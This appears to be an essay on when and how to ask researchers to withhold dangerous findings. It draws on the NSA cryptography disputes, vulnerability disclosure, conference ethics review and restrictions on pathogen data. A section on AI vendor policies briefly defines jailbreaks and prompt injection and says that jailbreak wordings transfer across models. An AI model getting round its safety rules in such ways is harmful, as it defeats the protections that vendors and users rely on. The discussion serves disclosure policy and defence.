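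Stanford's lawyer concluded that Hellman could legally publish. He said the university would defend Hellman if the government prosecuted, but Hellman would have to serve any jail sentence himself. He advised against letting two graduate students present their own papers, because a long court case would hurt them more than a tenured professor. Hellman gave the talks in October while the students stood beside him on stage, and the government took no action.

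Meyer's letter led no one to withhold results, and it brought *Science* and the *New York Times* to the researchers' side. Hellman recalled that the press supported them because journalists also cared about the freedom to publish. But the letter did not create all the interest in cryptography. In August *Scientific American* described a new code from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and 7,000 people wrote in for the technical report, which they had good reasons to want even if they had never heard of Meyer.

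The government also ordered some inventors to keep their work secret. When George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office forbade him to disclose how it worked, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It did not tell him why, how long the order would last or whether he could appeal. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the outcry over this order and a similar one against three engineers in Seattle. The government withdrew both orders in 1978.

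Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA the month Meyer wrote his letter, went to California to ask the researchers why they cared so much about codes. They told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government would not do it for them. He still worried about foreign governments, but a bill to restrict research had no chance in Congress, so he turned to voluntary methods.

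One route was funding. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much American research, let the NSA comment on grant proposals in cryptography but reserved the right to ignore unexplained objections. In 1980 Inman warned that the likely results of work by two MIT researchers, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, could seriously harm national security. The foundation funded both. Adleman's grant required him to report any result that might need classifying and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated different terms for Rivest.

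Asking before the research begins has a weakness, because nobody knows yet what it will find. The NSA had approved an earlier grant to Rivest that helped produce RSA, one of the most widely used codes in the world. According to an internal NSA history, his proposal had been too general for the agency to notice the threat.

### How voluntary review worked

The second method was to ask authors to show the NSA their papers. The American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's lawyer. The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members, who had not asked for access to classified information, could not judge how much secrecy was needed.

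Under the voluntary system, authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and, as far as it could, explain any change or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to five people, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or accept the result.

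Davida, a member of the group, opposed any such system. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge about real codes, and he feared that voluntary review would become compulsory. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and found only two worrying. Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction.

Despite those numbers, the NSA worried that a truly important paper might slip through, because authors sent their work to journals at the same time. The lack of a serious dispute over 46 papers therefore does not show that the system would have stopped an important one. The authors most likely to resist the agency could also choose not to take part.

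The system lasted about ten years and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. It had suited a field with a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and fewer than 100 papers a year. Its reviewers were also among the world's best cryptographers. Nearly 920,000 AI papers appeared in 2025, so an AI agency could at most review a small, well-defined group of them.

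Inman later said that foreigners had adopted strong codes more slowly than he expected, so the damage was less than he had feared. He also came to worry about the theft of commercial and military secrets from poorly protected computers. He said he would now ask how quickly researchers could make good codes available. Hellman had regrets too, because he thought he had listened to his ego during the dispute instead of trying to understand the other side.

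| | Bird flu, 2011–12 | Milk, 2005 | Cryptography, 1977–81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The US government, on the advice of its biosecurity board | An assistant secretary at the health department | An NSA employee acting alone, then the NSA |
| Channel | *Science* and *Nature* | PNAS | The IEEE, then research funders and voluntary review |
| How the request became public | NIH announced it | Journalists with advance copies reported the protest | *Science* revealed where the letter's author worked |
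| What readers finally missed | Little or nothing, after months of delay | Nothing, after four weeks | Nothing from the 1977 conference; later review raised concerns about two papers |

The government had the most success in cryptography after it stopped threatening researchers and gave them a procedure that included reasons and a right to appeal. It also asked for very little. The physicists' committee of 1940 had worked in a similar way, but the war helped persuade authors to cooperate.

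### Reporting flaws to AI companies

AI researchers already use one kind of intermediary when they report flaws to a product's maker, the vendor. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately. The vendor confirms the flaw and writes a fix, and the two agree on a disclosure date. Once users have the fix, the finder publishes the details and takes credit. If the vendor does nothing, the finder can publish after an agreed deadline, which gives the vendor a good reason to hurry.

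This arrangement solves most of the problems of a withholding request. The delay has a purpose and an end, and no committee has to decide who may see the details, because only the vendor can remove the danger. It works for some AI flaws too. For example, if a flaw in a chatbot lets one customer read another's files, the company can fix it on its own computers, sometimes within hours.

Delaying publication until a vendor can repair a weakness achieves little when the weakness comes from how language models work, because no vendor can repair the whole class. A jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safety rules, may work on products from several companies, and blocking one wording often leaves others. Delay also achieves little if people have already downloaded a model's weights, because its maker cannot force them to install a repair.

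Coordinated disclosure makes even less sense for a capability finding. A better training method is not a flaw, and the AI company a worried researcher might report it to is among the organisations best able to use it. A researcher who wants advice about such a finding should ask someone who does not train large models.

### Which AI companies accept reports

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw. About 40% offered money for valid reports, and another 16% accepted reports without paying. The rest mostly gave an email address. Among companies that make AI models, only 8% had no channel.

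A company may have a reporting channel but not want reports about AI. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and his colleagues counted which kinds of flaw these policies accepted or excluded, though some vendors did not mention every kind.

| Kind of report | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets from outside) | 9 | 1 |
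| Prompt injection (slipping a model instructions that take over its behaviour) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

The companies were most interested in hearing about flaws that resemble ordinary security problems or threaten their own property. Google said it might be impossible to prevent jailbreaking completely, and OpenAI excluded some problems that it could not fix directly. Few vendors used impossibility as an excuse; more wrote that the behaviour was expected or that nobody had shown it did harm.

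An exclusion may only mean that the company will not pay for the report. Some vendors do not reward reports of harmful output but accept them through another channel, and Google has a separate programme for abuse of its products. A researcher with an excluded finding should therefore look for a safety contact before concluding that the company does not care.

Policies that mention AI are also more likely to protect the person who reports a flaw. Two thirds of them include a safe harbour, a promise of some legal protection for researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18% of the others. About two thirds also include a timeline for the company's response, compared with 31% of the others. Someone who asks a researcher to report a flaw before publishing it should check for both, because it is unfair to ask them to wait for a company that may never answer or may threaten to sue.

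These numbers describe policies rather than what companies do with the reports. They also go out of date quickly, since more than 15 of the vendors changed their AI rules in the first eight months of 2025. If a company has no channel for reports, a requester could suggest that the researcher contact a national cybersecurity agency, which may be better at getting the company's attention.

### Ethics review at AI conferences

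A conference seems like a natural place to take a request about an AI paper, since researchers care a lot about getting papers accepted. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had authors write broader impact statements about how their work might affect society, and several conferences introduced some form of ethics review around that time.

Shevlane studied this review alongside the staged release of GPT-2 and OpenAI's hosted access to GPT-3. He found that attempts to bring concern about risk into the publication of AI research had some minor successes but made slow progress. They met resistance from researchers and, more fundamentally, from the institutions themselves. He described the existing scientific field as an insecure basis for new rules.

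An author who wants a paper accepted has an incentive to keep controversial material out of the statement, including a candid account of how criminals could use the work. Applications may also be years away. A slightly better way to train image models may eventually contribute to surveillance, but neither the author nor a reviewer can say much about that from the paper alone.

A conference's main sanction is rejection, which takes away credit but does not keep the paper from readers. Conferences generally tolerate preprints, as Shevlane notes, so a rejected paper may already be online, and rejecting it on ethical grounds could even draw attention to it. Conferences also cannot control what people do with a published idea, since its author can demand a citation but cannot stop anyone from using the method.

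Ethics review is therefore more useful for changing a paper than for withholding one. A reviewer can make acceptance depend on a clearer warning or the removal of a harmful dataset, and most authors would rather make the change than lose the publication. Someone who wants a result withheld would do better to contact the authors before they submit, when there may be no preprint yet. A conference could help by offering confidential advice at that stage, but it would have to find advisers for people who may never submit a paper.

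### Restricting data instead of papers

Sometimes a journal can leave out a paper's dangerous data without changing the argument. In 2013 researchers described what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked to publish without placing its genetic sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* argues that this decision may have increased the risk, which is plausible because anyone developing a new antitoxin might have needed the sequence.

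In February 2026 a group of scientists proposed in *Science* that governments make such decisions in advance for a narrow range of new data about dangerous pathogens. More than 100 researchers from universities including Oxford, Johns Hopkins, Columbia and Stanford endorsed the idea, according to the American news outlet Newsmax. They were concerned about specialised AI models that learn from genetic sequences much as chatbots learn from text. A future model trained on sensitive viral data could make it easier to design a dangerous virus.

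Some developers of these models have voluntarily left virus data out of their training. But others can add it later if the data is on the internet and the model is available to modify. The researchers therefore wanted to restrict access to the data, as governments already do for medical records. Legitimate scientists could apply for access, and most biological data would stay open.

They also said governments should make sure the rules do not shut out scientists from poorer institutions or countries, and should regularly review the restrictions as AI improves. Both conditions answer complaints from the bird flu dispute. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a co-author, said sensitive data should not be online "where no one can track who downloads it".

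A general rule like this applies to every laboratory that produces such data, so it avoids much of the publicity that a request about a single paper attracts. No author has to feel accused, and the place to keep the withheld part exists before anybody needs it. The American biosecurity board had called for that kind of system in 2012 after failing to find one in time.

The hardest part is deciding what to restrict. Pannu acknowledged that no framework with expert backing yet identifies which datasets are dangerous. Restricting too much data would slow work on vaccines, while publishing a precise definition of the restricted data would tell malicious readers what to look for. The proposal covers new data, so it would not restrict sequences that people have already copied. A country that adopted it alone could not stop laboratories elsewhere from publishing the same data.

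Supporters can fairly reply that medical privacy rules are imperfect too, and that a determined person who gets past one control has still lost time and left a trace. This argument is stronger for restricting data than for restricting ideas. A skilled engineer can often reconstruct a training method from a summary, but nobody can reconstruct the thousands of accurate measurements that a modeller may need, which take years to collect.

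## Choosing a channel and judging the outcome

Someone who wants a finding withheld can privately ask whoever holds it, go through an institution such as a journal or funder, or ask in public. The table's entries are judgements based on a few cases, most of them from outside AI.

| | Private request | Public call | Request through an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreement | Fair, if the request is small and the holder trusts the requester | Hard to predict, because a powerful ally can raise it and an insulted holder can lower it | Good, if the institution controls publication or offers reasons and an appeal |
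| Attention if the holder refuses | Little, unless the holder publishes the message | A lot, especially for an obscure paper that is already online | Some to a lot, since more people know and governments tend to announce their requests |
| Reach to unknown holders | None | Some, if they recognise their own result in the call | Some, if they submit to the journal or apply to the funder |
| Effect on norms | Small, unless somebody reports the case later | Possibly large, for or against withholding | Large, if the request becomes a standing procedure |
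| Accountability | Weak until the record comes out | Strong, since anyone can reply | Depends on whether the institution publishes its reasons |

The best channel depends on the finding. If only one team has an unpublished draft, the requester has nobody else to reach and should mainly try to avoid attention. If a dozen groups are close to the same result, a message to one of them achieves little. Someone who wants to change how a whole field publishes has to speak in public eventually, but can use an old case as an example instead of a finding that is still secret.

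### A simple model of exposure

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. "Exposure" means how far a finding reaches people who could do harm with it. Exposure is 1 if nobody makes a request. The holder accepts a request with probability q, which leaves exposure at s. If the holder refuses, exposure becomes m, which is usually above 1 because the request has drawn some notice. Expected exposure is

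X = qs + (1 − q)m

Asking helps if X is below 1, that is, if q is greater than (m − 1)/(m − s). The numerator is the damage a refusal does, and the denominator is the difference between a refusal and an acceptance.

| Request | q | s | m | X | Asking helps if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private request | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Public call, refusal draws much attention | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
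| Public call, refusal draws little attention | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

On these numbers, a private request is worth making even if the holder has only a one in ten chance of agreeing. More holders agree to the public call, but it is worse than making no request if a refusal doubles exposure. The public call also has a higher s, because readers learn that the finding exists even when the call succeeds.

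The result depends heavily on m, the hardest number to estimate. With q at 0.6 and s at 0.5, the public call is better than silence if a refusal raises exposure by less than 75%, but better than the private request only if the increase is less than 12.5%.

### After a private refusal

A private refusal leaves exposure at 1.05, so going public helps only if X for the public request is below 1.05. The requester should also lower their estimate of q, because the refusal is evidence that this holder is hard to persuade.

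Suppose that 60 out of 100 holders would give in to a public call, and that 40 of those 60 would also agree in private. If the requester asks all 100 in private, 60 refuse. Only 20 of those 60 would give in to a public call, so its chance of success falls from 60% to 33%. If another refusal doubles exposure, X is 1.5, which is much worse than stopping. If another refusal raises exposure by only 20%, X is 0.97, a small improvement.

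A private refusal is weaker evidence when a public call would change the holder's situation. The Zurich researchers rejected the moderators' private request but gave up their paper within days of the public post, after Reddit had threatened legal action. Before going public, a requester should consider whether the call would bring a new argument or a party with power over the holder. If it would only bring more people repeating the same argument, the lower estimate of q is probably right.

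### What the model leaves out

The model covers only one finding, not the effect on later ones. A public call that fails may still persuade other researchers to consult a colleague before they publish, or it may do the opposite. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* warns that widely publicised criticism of a publication creates perverse incentives for people who want notoriety or citations.

A researcher who shares a draft in confidence and then reads about it in a public appeal will probably not trust the requester with another, and colleagues who hear about it probably won't share their drafts either. The requester may then learn about the next dangerous finding only after it is online.

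Finally, in the model, every fall in exposure is a gain, even when the finding would have been useful. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, and critics feared that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way. But some experts thought the paper helped defenders, because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Withholding the paper might have delayed that work.

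One way to include this is to add a term, c, for the value of the research that others lose whenever a holder agrees, measured as a fraction of the harm expected without a request. Asking then helps only if X + qc is below 1. For the private request in the table, this means c must be below 0.625. Few people could estimate c that precisely, but writing down even a rough value makes the requester think about what the paper is good for.

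### An order of steps

The following order begins with the steps that draw least attention. At each step there is a reason to stop.

1. **Describe the harm.** Write down who could use the finding and what they could do with it that they cannot do now. Stop if there is no plausible answer.
2. **Get a second opinion.** Ask one or two people who already know of the finding. Stop if they think a request is unnecessary and have good reasons.
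3. **Write a forecast.** Record when the holder will probably publish if nobody asks, when another group might, and who would use the result. Stop if the likely delay is too short for anyone to prepare a defence.
4. **Ask the holder in private.** Propose the mildest measure that would work, with an end date. Stop if the holder agrees, and review the agreement on that date.
5. **Ask for the reasons behind a refusal.** Stop if they are convincing. If the holder is worried about credit or about being the only one to wait, make one new offer that deals with this.
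6. **Approach one suitable institution.** It should be able to do something specific, such as delay a paper, repair a product or check the danger. Stop if it solves the problem, or if its experts examine the finding and disagree with the request.
7. **Estimate X for a public call.** Use the lower q, and go public only if X is below the present exposure. Otherwise, stop asking and help defenders prepare for publication.

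Contacting several institutions at once would be faster, but it increases the risk of a leak. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for unknown security flaws in widely used software, normally shares its reports only with the organisation that has to fix the flaw. The team had seen wider sharing lead to more leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

If the holder works for an AI company, the requester may also be able to appeal to someone more senior. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting sequence for independent evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They would first report serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety. They would then take unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and exceptional ones to a government. The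 later stages are necessary because the senior employee may have reasons to play down bad news, or too little authority to act on it. An outsider can follow the same order but usually has no agreed right to reach the board.

Threatening publicity could backfire on someone who asks for AI results to be withheld. Security researchers make this threat when they give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw, and it works because the maker wants the flaw to stay secret. The holder of an AI result wants to publish, so the same threat could amount to an offer of free publicity, and carrying it out could cause some of the harm that the requester hoped to prevent.

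### When to go public at once

A requester can skip the private steps if the finding is already widely known to people who could misuse it. A similar rule applies to an embargoed software flaw, which the finder and the maker have agreed to keep quiet. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from a centre that helps coordinate such reports, recommends ending the embargo immediately if attackers are already using the flaw. Everyone involved should then publish whatever advice is available.

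Google's policy also shortens the usual 90-day deadline to seven days when attackers are already using a flaw. But Google had extended Project Zero's deadlines in ten of 2,103 cases, four of which involved such flaws.

When a result is already widely known, the public message should tell people how to protect themselves, because there is little left to withhold. A preprint that twelve people have read is public but not widely known, so a private request may still be useful.

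Going public may also be the only option when nobody knows who has the finding. The public request should then describe a broad class of results, so that it does not point to a particular discovery, and name somebody who gives confidential advice. A requester who knows some of the researchers with the finding can write to them first and ask who else works on the subject.

The third reason is that the private route can't be relied on, either because the holder ignores repeated messages and publication is near, or because the person who decides on the request would profit from ignoring or hiding the danger.

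Article 15 of the EU's whistleblower directive offers a useful comparison. It protects people who go public about a breach of EU law if an earlier report led to no proper action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. It also protects them if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because the authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer.

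Publishing a paper rarely breaches EU law, so the directive would seldom protect someone who asks for results to be withheld. But a requester can still use its conditions as a check. For example, an editor who has read the request, consulted an expert and refused has not been captured, but a laboratory might be if its safety officer also decides when its products go on sale.

### What to reveal about a private dispute

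The holder and the requester can agree at the start on what each may later tell outsiders. Charnock and colleagues distinguished four levels of public disclosure for embedded assessments. The last column adapts those levels to a withholding request.

| Level | What the public learns about an assessment | Equivalent for a withholding request |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that it took place | Neither side mentions the request |
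| Statement | The company, the purpose and the dates | Who asked whom for a delay, when, and what the answer was |
| Summary | The scope, main findings, limitations and recommendations | The general kind of harm, the measure requested and each side's reasons |
| Detailed report | The methods, evidence and unresolved questions as well | The correspondence, without any details that are still dangerous |

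Charnock and colleagues recommended detailed reports at least every three months, because outsiders cannot judge an assessment without evidence. For a withholding request, publishing a statement or summary is usually safer while the finding is secret, and the correspondence can follow later.

A bare statement can mislead, however. Charnock and colleagues warned that people might take news of a review as a sign that the company's practices were adequate. Similarly, a laboratory could announce that it had "consulted outside experts" before publishing a paper without mentioning that they had objected. The statement should therefore say whether the two sides agreed.

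Charnock and colleagues also suggested that evaluators publish unresolved disagreements and say whether any redactions affect their conclusions. Another option was an exit clause, which would let the company block the findings but not the news that the assessment took place. A holder and a requester could adopt a similar rule that lets either of them veto the details but not hide the fact that there was a request. This would be a bad rule for an idea hazard, because news of the request might be enough to make others look for the result.

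Security researchers have tried publishing notices of this kind. Willis (2025) announced in July that Project Zero would reveal the existence of each report within about a week of sending it. Each notice gives the recipient, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Project Zero wanted to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products, because they are often slow to pass fixes on to users.

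The trial was still running in November 2026. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a report about macOS Frameworks that Apple received on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

Willis expected the notices to bring more public attention to unfixed flaws, but described them as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". That is reasonable for software, because people already assume a complex program has flaws. A notice that somebody had asked a small university group to withhold a training method would reveal much more, since most groups never receive such a request.

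An organisation that makes many requests could publish yearly totals instead. For example, it could report that it made nine requests and that five researchers agreed, without naming anyone. Outsiders would learn how often it asks and how often researchers comply, but not where to look for the withheld results.

Revealing the dispute is less risky after the paper has appeared. When a software maker refuses to fix a flaw, Google Project Zero publishes the details with an assessment of the maker's response. A requester could likewise wait for publication and then explain why the holder's reasons were weak. If hardly anyone has noticed the paper, though, saying nothing is still better.

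### Judging whether a request worked

It is easy to see whether a researcher complied with a request, but much harder to tell whether the request prevented any harm. Connor Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2, but the copy was weak, and two other students published their own two months later. A researcher who refuses to delay a paper may still add a warning that helps a company protect its users.

Withholding results can even leave people less safe. In 2013, researchers withheld the genetic sequence of a supposedly new botulinum toxin. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, other laboratories later received strains of the bacterium that makes the toxin and found that an existing antitoxin worked against it. The researchers had kept the sequence private as planned, but this had made it harder for others to discover that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

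To estimate the harm prevented, a requester has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the request, so it helps to write a forecast before asking. Suppose the forecast was that the holder would publish in March and a second group in May. If the holder waits until September but the second group publishes in May, the request delayed disclosure by two months, not six. If the manufacturer repaired the flaw in April, those two months may have been enough.

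Several things can show how far a finding has spread:

- **Copies.** Archived versions of a paper and duplicates of its code show whether removing the original would still achieve anything. They do not show whether anyone has used them.
- **Citations.** These show that other researchers have noticed the work. They arrive slowly, and criminals do not cite their sources.
- **Replications.** The first independent replication shows that secrecy no longer stops a capable group. It helps to find out whether that group had already started before the request.
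- **Coverage.** Articles that explain the finding matter more than articles that only report the quarrel. Specialist forums may matter more than newspapers.

A rise in any of these numbers after a request does not prove that the request caused it. The requester can compare the paper with several similar papers from the same month, much as the study of banned library books compared them with other titles. Suppose weekly downloads of the paper rise from 40 to 120 after a public call, while downloads of similar papers rise by 20%. The paper would probably have reached about 48 without the call, which leaves roughly 72 weekly downloads unexplained. The call may have caused most of them, but a conference talk that week could have too.

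Download counts also give every reader equal weight, but ten new readers in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the finding but could not have discovered it, matter more than a thousand who could never use it. Withholding an easy result may achieve little if the likely misusers are a few highly skilled groups, since they may have found it already. It could prevent much more harm if there are many unskilled misusers who might never have found the result themselves.

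A lack of known misuse is weak evidence that a request worked. If a finding had only a 2% chance of leading to an attack, there would be no attack 98% of the time even if nobody had asked the researchers to withhold it. Some misuse also goes undetected. For rare but very severe harms, the date of the first replication is usually a better guide, because it at least shows how much time defenders had.

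Google Project Zero's record of its deadlines shows how much a large number of cases can help in judging the outcome. By 29 July 2025 the team had counted 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline, and makers had failed to release a repair in time for only 95 of them. Those figures measure compliance, but the team also compared them with earlier practice. For more than a decade its researchers had let makers decide when to publish, and many repairs took over six months or never came. After the team introduced deadlines, one maker responded 40% faster over seven years, and another released security updates twice as often.

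That comparison suggests that deadlines work, but the makers might have become faster anyway as attacks on their products increased. Google also claims that attackers reuse flaws published after a missed deadline about as often as those published after a repair, but it gives no figures. Since the team is judging its own policy, outsiders would need those figures to check the claim.

An organisation that makes withholding requests could keep a similar record of what it asked for, the answer it got, the publication date and the first replication. It could also create a comparison group by tossing a coin when it cannot decide whether a finding is worth a request, then tracking the findings it left alone as carefully as those it made requests about. Collecting enough cases might take years, and the result would apply only to borderline findings, because nobody should leave a clearly dangerous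 one to chance.
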